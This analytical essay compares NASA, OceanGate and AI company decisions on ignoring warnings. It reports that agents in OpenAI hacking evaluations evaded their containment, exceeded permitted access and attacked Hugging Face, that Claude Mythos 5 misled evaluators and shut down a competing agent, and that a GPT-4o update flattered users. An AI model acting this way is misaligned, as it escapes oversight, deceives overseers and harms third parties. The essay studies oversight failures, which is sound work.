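Some people raised the alarm despite having a stake in the program. Ray worked for NASA, and Boisjoly worked for Thiokol, which would lose money if the shuttle stopped flying. The evidence favors Vaughan's explanation for the years of gradual acceptance, but pressure from NASA probably had more influence on Thiokol's decision the night before the launch.

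### Columbia

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Two weeks later, hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

NASA's original requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had hit it on many flights. Staff came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem, much as Feynman had seen them do with cracked turbine blades. Three months before Columbia's launch, a large piece of foam came off the same part of another shuttle's tank and dented a booster. That shuttle landed safely, and NASA kept flying while it studied the problem. During Columbia's flight, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The accident investigation board found that engineers again had to prove that the situation was unsafe.

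This repetition is some evidence for Vaughan's explanation, because most of the managers from 1986 had left by then. If a few ambitious people had caused the Challenger accident, replacing them should have helped more.

Both cases come from disasters, however, so investigators knew which warning to look for. NASA also accepted many other anomalies that never harmed anyone. It is hard to judge how unreasonable the engineers' confidence was at the time without knowing how often they accepted a similar problem and turned out to be right. An experiment avoids this difficulty by keeping the decision the same and changing only the outcome.

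### Judging a lucky manager

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the outcome varied. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and in a third had a problem but escaped failure by luck.

Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and significantly higher than the one whose mission failed, even though the lucky and failed managers had made the same choices and encountered the same kind of problem. Both NASA staff and students made this mistake.

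An organization that judges managers by outcomes will reward some of them for luck. Suppose ten managers each skip a review that would have found a serious flaw, and nine of the missions succeed by luck. Nine managers get good ratings and perhaps promotions, while the tenth is blamed for the same decision. The nine managers' colleagues conclude that the review is unnecessary.

Dillon and Tinsley also tested how near misses affect later choices. Two groups read the same data on the probability of failure, and one also read about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. The researchers' explanation is that the near misses lowered felt risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems, as distinct from calculated risk, the probability a person would state from the data.

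This can happen without any wish to believe the situation is safe. Participants who rated the manager had not made his decisions and gained nothing from a favorable rating. They apparently classified the near miss as a success because the mission had succeeded. In remarks quoted in Ribbonfarm's *Should You Count Near-Misses as Successes or Failures?* (2012), Tinsley also said people protect their egos by crediting past outcomes to their own control instead of chance. That motive may well influence managers who survive their own near misses, but it can't easily explain how strangers rated someone else.

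People who have survived a danger may also be right to feel somewhat safer. Suppose an engineer thinks a new rocket is equally likely to have a safe design, with a 2 percent risk of disaster per flight, or a dangerous one, with a 20 percent risk. If five flights return, her estimate of the risk should fall, because five returns are more likely with the safe design. But suppose three of the five came back with burned seals, and a surviving flight has a 10 percent chance of such damage if the design is safe and a 60 percent chance if it is dangerous. Her estimate should then be higher than it was before the flights.

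| Evidence the engineer uses | Probability that the design is dangerous | Risk of disaster on the next flight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 11% |
| Five safe returns | 27% | 7% |
| Five safe returns, three with burned seals | 94% | 19% |

Feynman criticized NASA officials for citing the safe return of earlier flights with eroded O-rings as evidence that the next flight would be safe. An engineer who records each flight only as a success or failure will become more confident with each safe return, even as evidence of danger grows. She can make this mistake even if her arithmetic is correct and she has no stake in the result.

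The experiment on later choices can't completely rule out this kind of reasonable updating. If the failure data fully determined the odds, past near misses should have made no difference. But a participant who doubted the data might have taken several near misses as a sign that the true risk was lower.

Near misses can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret them. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied hazards such as hurricanes and storms that threaten oil rigs. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), people took more risks when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but were more willing to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a homeowner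 whose house survives a hurricane may decide that it is sturdy, but if a tree has fallen just beside the bedroom, she may decide to leave next time.

The soot found on shuttle O-rings before the Challenger loss could be read as reassurance or as a warning. Managers emphasized that the seal had held, while Boisjoly emphasized that hot gas had passed the first ring. Similarly, when a monitor stops an AI agent from copying confidential files, the company can record a success for the monitor or an attempt that nearly succeeded. OpenAI's staff faced this choice with some of their alerts in 2026. A company could reduce the influence of luck by asking reviewers to rate the team's decisions before telling them whether the monitor worked.

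### The bang on the Titan

The submersible Titan took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic. It imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard. One of them was Stockton Rush, who had founded and led its operator, OceanGate. Rush had designed the vessel and was piloting it. Its hull was made mostly of carbon fiber, an unusual material for a vessel that carries people to such depths.

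As Titan returned from a dive in July 2022, the people aboard heard a loud bang. OceanGate had fitted the hull with sensors that recorded sounds and strain (how much the material deformed under pressure), and the strain readings changed after that dive. In its October 2025 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that layers of the carbon fiber had separated. It found that OceanGate had analyzed the sensor data incorrectly and so did not realize that it needed to take Titan out of service.

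Rush attributed the noise to the hull shifting in its metal frame. That was plausible, but it doesn't obviously explain why the hull deformed differently on later dives. OceanGate could have tested the explanation by taking Titan out of service and inspecting the hull for separated layers, but it took the vessel down again instead. According to PortNews, the Coast Guard found that the company had failed to investigate structural anomalies from earlier dives, and that exposure to the weather in off-season storage had probably weakened the hull further.

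Like troubling model behavior, the bang had both a harmless and a dangerous explanation. The sensors should have helped OceanGate tell which was correct, and Rush had promoted them as a safeguard that would warn of trouble before the hull failed. But a warning system only helps if someone interprets its data correctly and is willing to stop. The company relied on the sensors partly in place of outside certification, so if it misread them, nobody else was there to catch the problem.

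In 2025, the U.S. Coast Guard released a report of more than 300 pages on the loss of the Titan (*Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible*). Jason Neubauer, who chaired the investigation, called the deaths preventable (WBHM, *Coast Guard says Titan submersible deaths were preventable and faults company’s CEO*). People had repeatedly warned Rush, the company's CEO, about the danger, according to Deliso (2025, *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*). The investigators also described a toxic workplace in which the company suppressed safety concerns.

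The best-known objector was David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations. In 2018 he wrote a critical inspection report on the vessel, and OceanGate fired him. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency, and the company sued him. His report concerned an earlier hull, which OceanGate later replaced after finding a crack, so he did not predict the damage of 2022. But his dismissal showed other employees that they could be fired for objecting, which gave anyone who heard the bang and doubted Rush's explanation a reason to keep quiet.

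Rush's presence aboard is good evidence that he did not expect the hull to fail on that dive, even if he misled others about Titan's safety. It is harder to tell whether he believed this because he wanted the company to succeed. He had returned safely from many earlier dives in Titan, which could have made the risk feel smaller even if he had no money at stake. He may also have misunderstood the sensor data, as the NTSB's findings suggest. His treatment of critics is the strongest sign that he wanted a particular answer, since someone who mainly wanted an accurate one would have had good reason to keep people who looked for flaws.

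### A dominant founder and a large agency

At NASA, engineers calculated how much O-ring erosion was acceptable, project managers relied on their calculations, and senior officials relied on the managers' summaries. Each person could make a fairly small judgment and trust that others had checked the rest, so no single person had to believe that the O-rings were safe. Boisjoly presented his evidence to both NASA and Morton Thiokol the night before the launch, but his warning never reached the officials who could have acted on it.

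At OceanGate, warnings did reach Rush, who was in charge, and he rejected them. He had designed the vessel, sold the trips, piloted the dives and decided whether they would go ahead, so a mistaken belief of his could affect every stage, and he could fire people who challenged it. Founders also tend to be more confident in their businesses than the evidence supports, so a company that depends on its founder's judgment may be too optimistic from the start.

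Better reporting would have helped NASA more than OceanGate. If the launch director had heard the Thiokol engineers' objections himself, he would probably have delayed Challenger's launch. Sending another memo to Stockton Rush, OceanGate's chief executive, would probably have changed little. OceanGate needed someone Rush could not fire who had the authority to stop Titan's dives, such as an independent certifier whose approval of the hull was mandatory.

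A large AI company can have both weaknesses. Its test results may pass through several teams before they reach the chief executive, who may also be a founder with a strong belief in the product. Letting safety staff report directly to the chief executive fixes only the problem NASA had. If the chief executive's judgment is biased, those staff also need a way to reach a board or regulator that can stop the release.

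## Warnings OpenAI staff had in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI has published accounts of two occasions when some of its staff noticed a problem and the company went ahead anyway. In April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, although some of its expert testers had doubts. In 2026, staff saw AI agents break the rules of their test environment weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked another company. OpenAI has disclosed much about what happened in both cases but very little about what its employees were thinking, so any conclusion about motivated reasoning must be tentative.

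### The GPT-4o update

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company published this explanation of its mistake within about a week of the release.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the model's sycophancy came from combining several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers as an extra reward signal. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

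The people who approved the launch had several kinds of evidence about the new version.

| Evidence before the launch | Result | Why it didn't reveal the sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version | It measured approval, which a flattering model can win |
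| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off | They worried more about tone and style, and nobody named sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | None | OpenAI had not included one in its launch process |

OpenAI then had to decide whether its testers' subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well.

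The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Numbers and impressions

A favorable user trial was poor evidence against sycophancy. OpenAI had used users' ratings both to help train the model and to help judge it, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also have done well in the trial.

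Suppose a manager thinks that one update in ten has a serious behavioral flaw, and that testers are four times as likely to feel uneasy about a flawed update as about a sound one. She also believes that sound updates are three times as likely as flawed ones to do well with users. If testers are uneasy about an update but it does well in a user trial, she will put the probability of a flaw at 13 percent. But if flattery makes flawed updates one and a half times as likely as sound ones to do well, she should put it at 40 percent. She could make this mistake even if she had no wish to launch, by overlooking what the trial measured.

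Relying on numbers was not obviously unreasonable. People often dislike a change of tone at first, and a company that delayed every update over a vague complaint would release very few. OpenAI could also reverse the launch, and did within days. The more often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates, the less weight their doubts about this one deserved. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, but it has not published what testers thought of each one.

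OpenAI describes its hands-on testing as a check for problems that automated tests and user trials might miss. Testers can catch such problems only by raising concerns when the other results look good, so a rule that overrides them in those cases removes most of the reason for consulting them.

OpenAI also framed the decision in a way that favored a launch. It asked whether the testers' impressions justified holding the update back, rather than whether the user trial showed that the update was safe. Thiokol's managers faced a similar shift in the burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch.

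OpenAI's past decisions could help show whether motivated reasoning played a part. If it had also held back updates that testers liked because users had rated them poorly, it was following user ratings consistently. If it had instead cited testers' enthusiasm to dismiss poor ratings, it would seem to have chosen its evidence to fit its wish to launch.

### Other explanations for the launch

The lack of a test for sycophancy explains much of the decision. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. Some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI had little evidence about the risk when it made the decision because it had earlier prioritized other work, as the IBM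 developers had when they postponed work on users' trust.

Responsibility for the model's behavior was also poorly defined. Some safety tests could block a launch, but these mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress, and it had no formal rule for how much weight to give the testers' impressions.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a deadline forced the decision. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it may have thought a mistake would do little harm. The warning also looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. The testers complained about tone and style, and their comments were recognizable as a warning about sycophancy only after the company knew what to look for.

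These explanations can account for the launch without bias, but they don't rule bias out. The user trial's results were presumably what OpenAI wanted, so its staff may have had less reason to question what the trial measured. People in Ditto and Lopez's saliva experiment likewise accepted good results quickly and looked for faults in bad ones. The speed of the withdrawal suggests OpenAI's staff did not cling to their first judgment, although by then they had feedback from many more users, which was harder to dismiss than a few testers' unease.

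Afterward, OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is an impression and the user trial looks good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain updates early and announce even small changes. The new rule gives testers more influence, but someone still has to decide whether their unease is serious enough to stop a launch, and a manager who wants to release the model can find reasons to call it minor.

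### Staff decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of AI models when agents in the evaluation exceeded the access the company had permitted them. Some of them broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published the main dates in a technical report on August 26.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
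|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Not publicly known |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over an internal system at administrator level | Took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began closing the known security gaps |
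| July 7 | No new warning reported | Resumed the hacking evaluations |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led responders to evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face | Stopped the evaluations and informed Hugging Face |

The agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI took a week to learn that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The people who asked seem not to have suspected this yet, so they were probably not hiding anything. Their inquiry is little evidence of what the staff who had seen the earlier signs believed.

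### Who knew about the earlier signs

The team that noticed the message board in May and the responders who investigated the June alert knew about the board. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not, according to OpenAI, and they did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. Forlini adds that OpenAI's monitoring systems failed to alert the researchers who were running the evaluation.

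OpenAI has not publicly explained how this happened. The team in May might have told nobody, perhaps because it considered the behavior harmless. It might have filed a report that nobody read, or told a manager who decided not to pass it on. Only some of these possibilities involve a mistaken belief about the danger, and even that mistake could have been honest.

It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the evaluation on June 27. OpenAI wrote that on-call staff "advised" that stopping it was not required, so someone else may have made the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the staff decided this themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the technical report, promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve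 restarting it. This suggests that the existing rules had been unclear. The post also acknowledges that weaknesses in how staff escalated early signs contributed to the incident.

OpenAI's known failures resemble NASA's before the Challenger launch, where the warning never reached the top, more than OceanGate's, where it did. But that could be partly because of which facts OpenAI has released. Its published account of the earlier signs covers the internal team, the on-call staff and the leaders of the incident response, and does not show whether any more senior executive knew of the signs.

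### A security flaw or a sign about the model

Staff responded quickly and fairly thoroughly. They shut down the affected system on July 5, and OpenAI reported the vulnerability to the software's maker on July 6. The evaluations resumed on July 7, and by July 8 agents had found another way to reach the internet.

Staff seem to have treated the problem as a software flaw, which it was sensible to fix. But the events were also evidence about the agents, which had repeatedly looked for ways around their limits. If an agent keeps searching for gaps, closing the latest one may only delay it. OpenAI wrote that its staff did not yet understand at the time what the message board and the internet access implied about containing the agents and about the models' alignment.

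The explanation that required only a repair was also more convenient, because it let the evaluations resume within two days. Motivated reasoning could have made it more attractive. But security responders spend much of their time finding and closing flaws, so they could have reached the same conclusion out of habit or training.

This distinction also affects how much an earlier response would have helped. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its post of the same day that they "should have" done so. The second version comes closer to admitting a mistake. Neither statement is a claim that the breach could have been prevented, although The Next Web ran the headline *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If staff had responded in June by closing the known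 gaps, as they did in July, agents might well have found another one. Stopping the evaluations until someone had examined the agents' behavior would have been more likely to prevent the attack.

### Whether the June 27 judgment was reasonable

The alert came from an evaluation that asked agents to find and exploit security weaknesses, so some suspicious activity was to be expected. Anyone who knows what happened in July can easily forget that many similar alerts may have been harmless.

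Suppose an on-call team receives 400 alerts from such evaluations, and four of them are early signs of a serious breach. Three of those four look like the June 27 alert, but so do 12 of the harmless ones. An engineer who thinks an alert like this is probably harmless will be right 12 times out of 15.

Even if the engineer's estimate of the danger is accurate, she may still be wrong to let the evaluation continue, because she may be demanding too much evidence before stopping it. If a pause costs $20,000 and a breach costs $5 million, pausing after all 15 alerts would cost $300,000, while never pausing would lead to $15 million in damage, assuming a pause would have prevented each breach. Pausing would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach was above 0.4 percent.

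For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, which it apparently was not on June 27. The change should reduce the effect of optimism, since responders can no longer let an evaluation run merely because they think an alert is harmless. It may have less effect on alerts that somebody has already classified as less than severe.

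The actual responders may have known more than the engineer in the example. They had traced the activity to the message board, so the alert was no longer unexplained. If they had also known what the other team saw in May, they would have had a pattern to explain. OpenAI has not published what information they had, how likely they thought a breach was, or whether they compared the consequences of stopping with those of an attack.

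### Competing explanations for the missed signs

Missing safeguards clearly contributed to the incident. Beforehand, OpenAI was using software to monitor models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior in many training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That claim may somewhat overstate its ability, because the company also used findings from the investigation to improve the system's detection of this type of behavior.

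The evidence for time pressure is weaker. The quick restart in July is consistent with a tight schedule, but also with a sincere belief that the repairs had solved the problem. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so no launch of that model depended on the evaluation. But the company was also testing GPT-5.6 Sol at the same time, and a pause could have delayed other research.

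In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the predictable result of a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* partly supports a similar complaint. Five people familiar with the matter described years of internal warnings about security, and some employees had concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security.

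Those warnings concerned outsiders stealing the company's secrets, not agents escaping from tests. They suggest that managers gave security a low priority, but managers could have done so without underestimating the danger.

Fear of speaking up might also explain why a warning stopped with the team that first noticed it, but some evidence suggests otherwise. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they called the stated reasons a pretext, while OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. In an open letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that until then staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They had little reason to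 flatter the company after being fired, though describing its past culture as open also supports their argument that they had acted within its norms. On-call engineers may not have had the same experience as these safety researchers.

The public evidence best supports poor escalation and missing monitoring as explanations for the missed signs. Motivated reasoning may have affected the staff who saw the early behavior, but no published message or interview shows that they wanted to believe it was harmless. Normalization of deviance is also possible if they had previously seen agents break small rules without harm.

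### Outside investigations and the missing records

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* includes passages of the agents' written reasoning, but nothing comparable from OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a LessWrong commentary, criticizes the technical report for leaving out the reasoning of both the agents and the staff. The independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, doesn't fill this gap. Forlini reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, a period that began after the decisions in May and June and the response on July 5.

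OpenAI may still publish more. In July, a spokesperson told Fortune that the company's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review (*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). The committee's minutes could therefore include what staff told it and when. In August, OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing how it responded to incidents of this kind, separately from its technical report.

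By the end of August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web. TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in September.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the company ignored obvious signs of the agents' escape in the weeks before the attack (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). CBS News reports the allegation as OpenAI having "ignored or missed" the signs, which leaves open whether the company noticed them. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand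 what happened and would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

If the case proceeds, the state may be able to obtain internal messages the public has never seen. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) also mentions lawsuits by at least eight states over harm to ChatGPT's users, in which the states allege that the chatbots pretend to be agreeable and compassionate. Those cases might reveal records of the GPT-4o decision.

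Several kinds of record would help distinguish motivated reasoning from the alternatives.

| Record | Finding that would suggest motivated reasoning | Finding that would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' notes and launch decisions for earlier GPT-4o updates | Managers relied on whichever evidence favored a launch | Managers followed the numbers even when they counted against a launch |
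| The internal team's messages from late May | Its members discussed the cost of stopping, then accepted a weak harmless explanation | They reported the behavior and nobody answered |
| Log of the June 27 alert | Staff questioned the reasons to stop much more closely than the reasons to continue | They followed a written rule, or did not know about the events in May |
| Approval to resume evaluations on July 7 | The person who approved it knew about the message board and dismissed it without an investigation | That person knew only about flaws that staff had already fixed |

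Private messages may not settle the question, because people who reason toward a conclusion they want usually have sincere arguments for it. Comparing many incidents would be more informative. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News, the company had disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The full set would let investigators compare the signs before the Hugging Face attack with signs that led to nothing, reducing hindsight bias.

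They could also check whether staff were slower to stop evaluations that mattered more to the company. A difference would not prove bias, because important evaluations might use more capable models or have more experienced staff. OpenAI could avoid this problem by asking on-call engineers to judge disguised descriptions of past alerts and telling a random half of the engineers that a launch depended on the evaluation.

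## Company risk assessments, outside reviews and withheld models

If having a stake in the outcome makes AI company staff judge evidence too favorably, outsiders who see the same evidence should usually be more worried than they are. Anthropic has repeatedly shown its risk assessments to METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials of AI coding tools, which makes it possible to check this.

METR's early verdicts varied. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that two of its Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and acknowledged that its own methods would not have held up against a company trying to game the review. In March, METR (2026) found that a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally presented its evidence clearly. But in May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February assessment of the risks from automating AI research,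 though the assessment could still be correct.

### The October review of misalignment risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the models the company had by July 15. One part assesses the risk from misalignment (behavior that departs from what the developers intended) in high-stakes settings. The argument there depends on eight claims, one of which is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects all their behavior but was missed by the company's tests.

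Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese news report, describes some of the test results behind the change. Claude Mythos 5 misled evaluators about the quality of its work, tried to get around the limits of a test environment and shut down a competing agent. Anthropic noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so it chose the higher of two defensible ratings. Motivated reasoning would favor the lower one, although a company that promotes itself as careful also stands to gain from a cautious rating.

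On October 20, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call it "relatively lightweight" because they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR questioned the method but agreed that the risk was low. In this case, the outside reviewers were not clearly more worried than the company.

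The outside reviewers' agreement is fairly weak evidence that Anthropic's staff were unbiased, because those staff had chosen and described the evidence. Suppose a team examines 20 suspicious transcripts, explains away 15 and describes the other five in its report. A reviewer who reads only the report may reason correctly about the five and still underestimate the risk.

Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers may soften criticism in advance to avoid a veto, even if the company never uses it. But METR had already criticized Anthropic publicly in May, so it was evidently willing to criticize the company.

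### What Anthropic wrote publicly and privately

METR's next review, published on November 5, covered the part of the August report on automated research. Anthropic treats it as an early warning if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it was before AI helped with the research. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post about the August report, notes that Anthropic's data showed progress speeding up, but not enough to meet this threshold.

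The public and private versions of the report differed in how confident they sounded. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version described the gain in research speed from AI as significant but less than a doubling, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x.

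METR calculated from one of Anthropic's indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. KSL reported that METR also wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

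This disagreement is poor evidence that Anthropic's staff deceived themselves. They had included the more alarming possibility in the private report, so the gap was mainly between what the company thought and what it told the public. The company may have simplified a complicated finding, wanted to keep details from competitors, or preferred not to announce that it might have crossed its own threshold. If it chose the wording to hide a doubt, that would be closer to strategic misrepresentation than to motivated reasoning.

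A sharp threshold also makes small wording choices important. A company can truthfully report a best estimate of 1.9 as "below 2" even if there is a 40 percent chance that the true value is above 2. Readers who see only the words will probably think the company is much surer than it is. Anthropic could have avoided this by publishing the estimate and its range, although it may have considered the numbers sensitive.

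### METR's assessment of the pace of research

On the same day, METR published a more thorough study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR worked with the company from August 12 to October 29. It interviewed staff and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the rate of improvement had risen by a factor of 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI but considered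 this figure very uncertain.

Most readers can't check these conclusions. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

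Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on the day of publication. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's findings harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to its safety policy.

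His reply gives little sign of a large disagreement between insiders and outsiders. The secrecy is hard to interpret, because publishing the causes of the speed-up might help less careful companies, but withholding them also protects a company that was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. We can't tell from the redactions which reason mattered more.

### Why METR's estimate was higher

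Several of the available estimates differ partly because they use different data.

| Estimate | How much faster than before | Models included |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's private August report | Just below 2 times | Models up to July 15 |
| Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times | Not published in the accounts of the card |
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times | Fewer new models than METR used |
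| METR's benchmark estimate in November | 1.9 times | Unreleased models finished as late as October |

METR attributed the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 to its use of newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October. Someone at Anthropic who had only the earlier data could therefore have reached a lower figure without being biased.

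Neither later data nor METR's wider access can explain its criticism of the August report, though, because METR based the figure of 1.97 on numbers that Anthropic's staff already had when the company wrote the private version.

The evaluators' own leanings may also have affected their judgment. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to the company to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. The earlier experiments, in which agents estimated a company's value, suggest that working for someone can bias people even without a financial incentive.

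Such ties should make METR more lenient, so they make its criticism more credible and its agreement less so. But people who choose to work for a nonprofit that measures dangerous AI abilities may already be more worried than most, and could interpret an ambiguous result too pessimistically whether or not they have ties to Anthropic.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so they apparently did not just find what they expected. METR also gave reasons its estimate could be too high, including that its benchmark index measures tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The influence of prior beliefs would be easier to judge if METR's reviewers recorded their predictions before seeing a company's data.

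thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo generally can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. These terms should make it easier to distinguish a disagreement about evidence from an effort to keep it private, though thezvi thinks they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised.

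### What staff said about their own productivity

In another comparison, outsiders were less alarmed than Anthropic. Staff who used its most capable internal model reported in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. This was roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

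A large speedup in coding can produce a much smaller speedup in research overall. Suppose writing and testing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it 12 times as fast, while the other half, such as meetings and waiting for training runs, takes as long as before. The whole job then takes about 54 percent of its former time, so the researcher works only 1.85 times as fast. Even if she reports her coding speedup accurately, she may give a manager a greatly inflated idea of how fast the research is moving.

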